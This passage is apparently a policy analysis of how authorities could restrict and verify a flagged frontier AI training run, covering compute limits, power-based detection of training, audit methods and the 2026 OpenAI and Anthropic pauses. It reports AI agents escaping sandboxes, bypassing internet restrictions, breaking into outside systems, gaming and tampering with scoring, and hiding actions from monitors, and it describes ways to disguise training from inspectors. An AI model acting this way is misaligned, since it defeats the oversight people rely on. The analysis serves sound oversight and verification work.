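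In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, directed the safety training of an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples. The early version had already received some safety training, and the score covers only the ten problems in the study.

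The experiment checked whether the methods reduced the model's capability, but not whether they increased it. A method failed if the trained model did clearly worse on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore can't say whether their methods would satisfy an order that forbids making the model more capable. The system could also do capability research with few changes. If someone replaced the safety tests with coding tests, the same agents could search for ways to make a model better at programming.

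An authority that permits automated safety research should therefore approve both the training data and the tests the agents are trying to improve on. It should also require the agents to run on a model that is not flagged, which Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 suggests is possible. Otherwise the flagged model could spend the 60 days doing AI research labeled as safety work.

The authority should also be cautious about the evidence such agents produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so ten analyses by copies of one model aren't ten independent opinions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a monitor also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts,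 mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on safety fine-tuning seems far too generous for so few examples. Suppose each of the 2,400 examples is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the model has a trillion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so one pass through the examples would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The run in the example uses that much in a quarter of a second. A hundred attempts with ten passes each would use 3 × 10²² FLOP. Safety training by RL would need more, but an authority could start with a limit of 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in the model order, and raise it if the developer showed a need.

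A low limit on the number of training examples wouldn't rule out capability gains, because a few thousand well-chosen examples might teach a model to make better use of abilities it acquired in pre-training. The authority would still need to read the examples and test the resulting model.

### What a scaling freeze stops

A scaling freeze limits only the amount of training, so no one has to judge its purpose. In the example, it withholds nearly all of the remaining 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of RL. This matters because gains from RL build on one another. Once a model begins to solve a harder kind of task, training on its successful attempts makes further success more likely. A freeze interrupts this process for the flagged model, but research into better training methods continues.

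Scher and colleagues and Barnett cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from a factor of three a year to a factor of sixty. If the annual factor is r, the gain over 60 days is r^(60/365) − 1. The table applies this formula to both ends of the range and to a factor of six, chosen for illustration. It also shows the effective compute of a new run of 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit in the example, if the run began on day 60 and used the best methods available by then.

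| Annual improvement in efficiency | Gain over 60 days | Value of a new run of 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by the standards of day 0 | Days until such a run would match the planned 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 20% | 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 164 |
| 6 times | 34% | 8.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 101 |
| 60 times | 96% | 12.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 44 |

These rates describe the whole field. A frozen model doesn't become 20% or 96% more capable, because its stored weights don't change when somebody publishes a better training method. Better methods improve new models, including any that the developer trains on its idle chips. They can improve the flagged model only through whatever training the order permits.

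The last column suggests how long freezing one run can delay the suspected ability. At the slowest rate, another developer could start a run no larger than the frozen one after about five and a half months and expect it to match the model that the freeze prevented. At the fastest rate, the developer could do this before the 60-day order expired. The new run would take another 61 days at the pace in the example. A freeze can therefore provide time for a check, but it would have to cover other runs as well to give longer-term protection.

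Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress in one step. They worry particularly about future inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference. These could improve a frozen model directly, because a freeze allows a little fine-tuning and usually doesn't limit inference.

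More computation at inference can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. If attempts are independent, a model that breaks into a network 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In practice they are only partly independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. Barnett notes that reaching dangerous capabilities this way may take so much computing power that only large clusters, which are the easiest to monitor, could supply it.

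Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether limits on computing power should count only pre-training or also later training and inference. In the example, pre-training is over, so a freeze that counted only pre-training would stop nothing. The order should therefore count all training, exempt evaluation and set a separate limit on other inference.

### Accounts of computing power

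An inspector can estimate a job's total computation from the number of chips it used, their speed, how long the job ran and how busy the chips were. The example run would need about 290,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at 40% of their maximum speed. Developers already keep these records to manage their costs, so an authority could ask for them immediately.

Checking these accounts without trusting the developer is harder. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose chips that enforce a limit on computation and reviews of computing logs, but acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require changes to hardware, are not ready to use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses a record of electricity use to derive an upper limit on how much undeclared computation could have occurred. That limit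 becomes much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work.

Compute accounts can show that 40 days of RL did not take place, but they are too coarse to check a small allowance for safety work. If the developer uses the same cluster to train a different model for 60 days, that training takes 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 1% error in the accounts is then 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 60 times the lower limit of 10²³ suggested above. The less fine-tuning an order permits, the more inspectors have to look at individual jobs instead of totals.

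### Separating training from inference

Inspectors could also measure the chips' activity. When a model answers a question, the chip performs only a forward pass, which turns the prompt into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and then an update, which changes the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it draws electricity in a distinctive pattern.

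Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The sensor matters because inspectors who distrust the operator can't rely on the chip's own readings alone, since those pass through software the operator controls.

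Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same type of chip. He recorded the current during permitted work and had a program flag any readings that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. It also detected all 188 bursts of training inserted into ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

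Both experiments used a single chip. If the false alarm rate held across 1,000 chips, monitoring them would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, but that rate is based on one alarm, which is too few to establish it. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. His method needs recordings of every permitted activity. When he left out recordings of the stage at which a model reads its prompt, the program flagged all activity from that stage.

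An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, not that a model has changed. Kimpson's program flagged a run that discarded every update just as it flagged ordinary training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for signs of training in the electricity use of a whole data centre, which would need far fewer sensors, but it tests the idea on simulated data.

Even a perfect version of these methods would not be enough to check compliance with a safety-only order. Such an order permits some training, and the chip performs the same arithmetic whether the examples teach a model to refuse requests or to attack networks. Neither experiment tried to distinguish training by its purpose.

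### How reinforcement learning blurs the line

In RL, the model generates attempts by inference, and only the updates that follow are training. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six. If the program trains on every attempt, a quarter of the computation is inference. If it keeps only one attempt in eight, the share rises to nearly three-quarters. Inference takes up an even larger share of the time, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

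A developer can also generate the attempts on one group of chips and update the weights on another, sending the new weights back to the first group after each round. Most of the chips would then look like chips serving customers. Every training recording Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete update, but several minutes may pass between updates in RL, and neither they nor Kimpson tested it. Barnett warns that future developments might blur the distinction between training and inference, and RL already does so to some extent. Inspectors would have to find the chips that perform the updates or watch for new weights arriving at the first group.

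RL also makes evaluation harder to separate from training. In the cyber test, the model attempts break-ins and a program scores them, which is also the first half of a round of RL. A developer that keeps the records could later train the model on its successful attempts. The model order requires 500 new attempts, so it would produce training examples of the ability under suspicion. The outside evaluators should hold these records, and the order should forbid training on them.

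### Logs, re-runs and weight comparisons

The developer could give inspectors a log of every job it ran on the cluster, and the inspectors would then have to confirm that the log is complete and accurate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to let an operator prove that no undeclared job ran, but that proof would not show whether the declared jobs were allowed.

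Inspectors can check a log's accuracy by repeating a sample of the jobs it records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates this for inference by reproducing a language model's outputs exactly across four types of Nvidia chip, using ordinary software, provided the inspector knows the relevant settings. If 1% of the entries in a log were false, repeating 300 chosen at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation took place as declared without anyone repeating it, but they require a lot of extra computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures this overhead for inference, for a light form of fine-tuning and for training only on a small scale.

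Even with an accurate log, someone has to examine a job's content to establish that it was safety work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review training methods and training data, and that automatic classifiers read prompts, tool use and outputs to detect forbidden research. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to confirm that medium-sized runs use only methods on an approved list. These proposals concern a long-term halt to AI research, but they could be applied to a flagged run. The checks would detect a new training technique or a set of attack programs more easily than ordinary training examples that serve both safety and capability work.

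Comparing weights can help in a limited way. On the day the run is flagged, an inspector could compute a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. If the stored file has the same hash on day 60, nobody has altered it. Engineers routinely check files this way, so this requires no new research. But a matching hash doesn't rule out an altered copy elsewhere, and permitted fine-tuning will always change the hash.

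For a safety-only order, inspectors could instead start from the original checkpoint, repeat the declared fine-tuning with the declared examples and compare the result with the developer's model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for verifying international agreements, of which three include re-running declared work and four include cryptographic proof of training. With only a few thousand examples, a complete re-run would take little compute. However, exact matches have been demonstrated for inference but not for frontier training, so inspectors would need to decide how much difference to tolerate. Measuring how far the weights have moved can't replace the re-run, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

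### Inspectors on site

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras. Barnett suggests continuous resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. These precedents show that states and companies can accept inspectors, but AI inspectors would have to understand code and training data rather than look for physical material, as nuclear inspectors do.

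Under an order that allows only safety work, an inspector inside the company could read each proposed job, approve it before it ran and keep a copy of the examples. Re-runs and tests for capability gains would then check the inspector's judgement. This would require people with the right expertise and a developer that grants access, but no new technology. Approving every job would be slow if the developer wanted to run hundreds of automated experiments, so the inspector might instead approve the tests and data sources once and review a random sample of the jobs.

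### What each order would require

The table compares the checks. The third column assumes that the developer cooperates and lets inspectors into its facilities.

| Order | What inspectors must confirm | What they could do now | What nobody has yet demonstrated at this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release bar | Nobody outside the company has access, except approved evaluators | Check customer accounts, hosting contracts and products on sale | Proof that no copy of the weights has left |
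| Complete stop | No job uses the flagged weights | Seal the stored copies, or switch off the whole cluster | Independent proof that other jobs on a working cluster don't use the weights |
| Scaling freeze | Training stays within the limit | Compare the developer's accounts with its chip records | Independent measurement precise enough for a small allowance |
| Safety-only order | All training is safety work, and staff use the model for nothing else | Read and approve each job, repeat a sample and test for capability gains | An automatic way to tell the purpose of training |

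A ban on release is the easiest order to check because customers, competitors and journalists would notice a new product within hours. A private transfer of the weights to a partner would be much harder to detect, but that is true under every order in the table.

A complete stop is easy to confirm if the authority shuts down the whole cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a shutdown the reliable last resort when other monitoring leaves doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a facility from a single point. If the cluster keeps working on other models, inspectors have to rely on sealed storage and job logs. They also can't rule out a copy running elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but that a few chips can run a frontier model.

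A safety-only order needs most of the checks for a complete stop, plus a judgement about every training job. An authority with legal access to a cooperative developer could manage this for one model over 60 days, especially if it limited fine-tuning to 10²³ FLOP and approved the examples in advance. Rival governments would find it much harder, because chip monitoring is still at the prototype stage and each government would have to let the other's experts read its training data. Until that changes, if one government flagged a run in the other's territory, both could confirm a shutdown of the whole cluster much more easily than compliance with a safety-only order.

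## What the company pauses of 2026 showed

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI paused again in September and stopped more of its work than it had the first time. No authority ordered these pauses, and the companies decided what to stop and when to resume. Even so, the pauses are the closest real examples of partial restrictions on frontier models.

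### OpenAI's measures by date

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| From about 20 July | Inference on research clusters by frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Inference without such tools and, fairly soon, a limited form of code execution |
| Two weeks, probably starting by 4 August | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Other research and work on products |
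| From 7 August | Work on its Astra model that fell short of new security controls | Astra training and testing that met them |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | One training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Tests of its own defences and, apparently, customers' use of released models |

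The July measure was a tool cut-off like the one in the model order, but it applied only to research clusters. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reviewed its paused jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also reported that it quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, which comes close to a complete stop for that model.

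OpenAI described the two-week pause on RL without giving its start or end date. The pause came after the attack, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July, and by 18 August the company was writing about the pause in the past tense. If it was over by then, it began no later than 4 August, before the company had reached any conclusion about Astra. The pause covered only models intended for deployment, so without the quarantine OpenAI could have kept training the research model behind the attack.

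### Astra

Astra is the closest real case to a flagged run, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model had done any known harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It based this on a few days of preliminary evaluations and on expert assessments. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, one way for a model to reach the critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

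OpenAI immediately paused work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also told the US government that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The check took 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on an existing test of writing attack programs for known flaws, but the company worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, and while doing so found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of an operating system. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra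 had reached the critical level.

OpenAI could not have gathered this evidence under a complete stop, because almost all of it came from running the model. The invented example also included the doubt about the old test, which OpenAI settled with new test material in less than half of the 60 days assumed in that example.

The check confirmed the danger, but OpenAI went ahead, which is the opposite of what the model order would require. It had already restarted the largest RL run on 28 August, and on 1 September it announced that it would soon release Astra, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's condition for resuming was that its safeguards met a new standard, whatever the tests showed about the model's abilities. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) likewise describes the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development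 at the critical level, to give the company time to work out further protections.

That is a defensible way to end a restriction on a model that is certainly capable of harm, since the alternative may be to restrict it permanently. But someone has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and here the developer, OpenAI, did so itself. It was also rewriting the framework it used for that judgment at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

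### The September pause

In September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A Reuters text published by NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, while Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's own report, dates it to 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because The Tribune quotes OpenAI as resuming on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause began on 20 September. The "2" in the Reuters text is probably a "20" missing its zero.

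The reports also disagree about the cause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the pause to incidents from the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours before the pause became public on 25 September. OpenAI's report attributes the pause to the 20 September incident, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) points out. The earlier incidents may have made the company more cautious, but its stated conditions for resuming concerned the gap in its network restrictions.

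OpenAI first stopped the affected run. It later extended the halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" involving its most capable models. The 11 days therefore seem to run from the first stop. If OpenAI imposed the wider pause only on 25 September, that pause lasted about six days.

The statement lists no exemptions, but the pause it describes did not cover less capable models or inference without tools. The phrase "with tool-use" could apply only to inference or also to training and evaluation. If it applies to all three, pre-training on stored text could have continued. OpenAI's account of the resumption mentions only RL and internal inference, which fits that reading but doesn't prove it. The word "internal" suggests that customers could use released models throughout the pause.

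The clearest exemption was for testing the defences. OpenAI had made further red-teaming, in which testers attack a company's own systems to find weaknesses, a condition for ending the pause. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says the company used its strongest models for this. Some of its most capable models were evidently running with tools during a pause on such work. Testers need the same exemption under any order meant to allow time for a check, and it carries the same risk.

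During the tests, agents escaped from their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had exploited, and says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. It resumed training without internet access. It will not resume training the model that got around the restrictions, although training had already been penalising that behaviour. In the FDA's terms, OpenAI put a temporary hold on most of the work and terminated one model.

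The incident also exposed a weakness in orders that tighten automatically. OpenAI had expected the run to stop by itself after the alert, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's rule gave them 30 minutes to settle an alert before pausing the work. An authority that relies on an automatic stop should have someone test it by triggering it before the order begins.

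### What resumed first and what it cost

In August OpenAI moved its research jobs one by one into more secure environments, giving priority to safety and alignment work. This had some of the effect of a safety-only order without permanently forbidding anything. Safety research could restart first and help determine whether other work should resume, while a significant number of jobs involving Astra or cyber abilities waited. The arrangement still required someone to distinguish safety work from capability work, and OpenAI did this itself. A developer under competitive pressure might classify too much of its research as safety work.

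The new monitoring took a lot of computing power. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computation as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. By the rule of thumb given earlier, inference makes up between a quarter and nearly three-quarters of the arithmetic in RL, so monitoring would add roughly 5% to 15% to the RL total. If the developer in the invented example had to run the monitoring on the same chips, its 40 days of RL would take two to six days longer. Generating text ties up chips for longer than its share of the arithmetic suggests, so the delay could approach eight days, which is still far less than the delay from a 60-day stop.

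The total cost of the pauses is unknown. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

Research also continued. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, while the largest RL run was on hold. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents. The number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, since researchers may learn less from ten small experiments than from one large run, but the record suggests that they moved to work that was still permitted. That makes a partial restriction easier for a developer to bear, but it would be less reassuring to an authority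 worried about AI research speeding up, because much of that research continued during the pause.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed its pauses on 31 August. After finding that its models had broken into real systems, it paused external cyber evaluations of models it had not yet released, and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. For several weeks, it also stopped using the RL environments it considered higher-risk with those models. An RL environment is a training task together with the software the model works in and the program that scores the model's work. The company gave no exact dates, but the pauses fell between late July and the end of August.

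Both kinds of evaluation had resumed by 31 August, as had most RL. Some high-risk environments were still on hold because staff had to review them by hand first, and others were waiting for an updated version of a program that detects escape attempts. During evaluations, this program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to modify it for RL, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. The company also asked outside testers to commit to new practices, such as having the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision before the real test.

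Unlike the orders discussed so far, Anthropic's approach divides training by task. In the invented example, the developer could continue RL on mathematics and ordinary programming but leave out tasks that involve probing networks. This would cost the developer less than stopping all RL, and inspectors could check it by reading the list of environments. It would protect less well against the suspected ability, though, because programming skill helps a model break into networks.

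Anthropic had also restricted its own work earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview after seeing the model game its scoring, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system for reviewing them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work.

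None of this prevented the break-ins. One had already happened in January, but others came later, and Anthropic says its spring security work overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release checks had also failed to detect misalignment this severe. A long and costly effort can fail to address the source of danger if nobody has identified it.

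### What the pauses show is feasible

A frontier developer can restrict its work quickly on preliminary evidence. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra the day after concluding that it could not rule out the danger. It restarted its largest RL run after the hold, and Anthropic rolled its run back three days and kept the rest. Both cases support the earlier claim that a halt delays a run but doesn't erase the work already done.

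Developers can also divide their work finely enough for a partial restriction to be practical. Between them, the two companies chose which work to stop by model, training stage, task, access to tools and the security of the environment. An authority could write any of these divisions into an order. OpenAI also showed that a company can move to a wider restriction within days when narrower controls fail. However, the September pause was a new decision, made 23 days after the largest RL run had restarted, when the earlier restriction was no longer fully in force.

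The companies chose restrictions they could accept, which limits how far these findings apply to an order they opposed. They had also made no lasting promise to stop. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February. In mid-August it argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards, although it stopped some RL environments around the same time. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again but will itself decide when to do so.

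The pauses also provide little evidence about what happens to a company that stops alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some work in August, so neither faced a rival working entirely at full speed, and both resumed within weeks. A 60-day stop at one company while its closest rival continued would be a much harder test of whether developers comply.

### Why they don't show that pausing works

There is no way to know whether a pause reduced the danger, because no similar company carried on unchanged for comparison. A pause without a serious escape is only weak evidence that pausing helped. If serious escapes happened at random about once every 60 days, two weeks would pass without one about 79% of the time, even if no company had paused. By the usual 95% standard, it would take about 180 days without an escape to conclude that the rate had fallen.

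Comparing incident counts from before and after a pause is also misleading, because both companies improved their monitoring at the same time. Better monitoring finds more incidents even if the models behave better. The September incident can therefore be read as a failure of containment or a success of monitoring. OpenAI's restrictions on internet access had failed, but its monitoring detected the failure, and staff ended the run before any reported damage.

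The companies have published some direct tests of their safeguards. In one, OpenAI gave models its hardest cyber tasks and made it possible to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also tested new safeguards for the long-running model whose internal use it had paused, by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. But the company already knew about those situations when it built the safeguards, and the next failure may look different. Both results concern changes in training or monitoring, which OpenAI might have made without a pause.

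Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 RL environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good support for removing faulty environments, which the April freeze gave staff time to do. It doesn't establish that the freeze was necessary, or how many faulty environments remained. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

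Almost all of these facts come from the companies themselves, often well after the event. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't disclose this until 23 October, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. One result of the September pause has outside confirmation. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and the Brotli project has since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

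The company's internal repairs are harder to confirm. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An authority that makes repairs a condition of resuming a run would need the right to send its testers back in to check them first.
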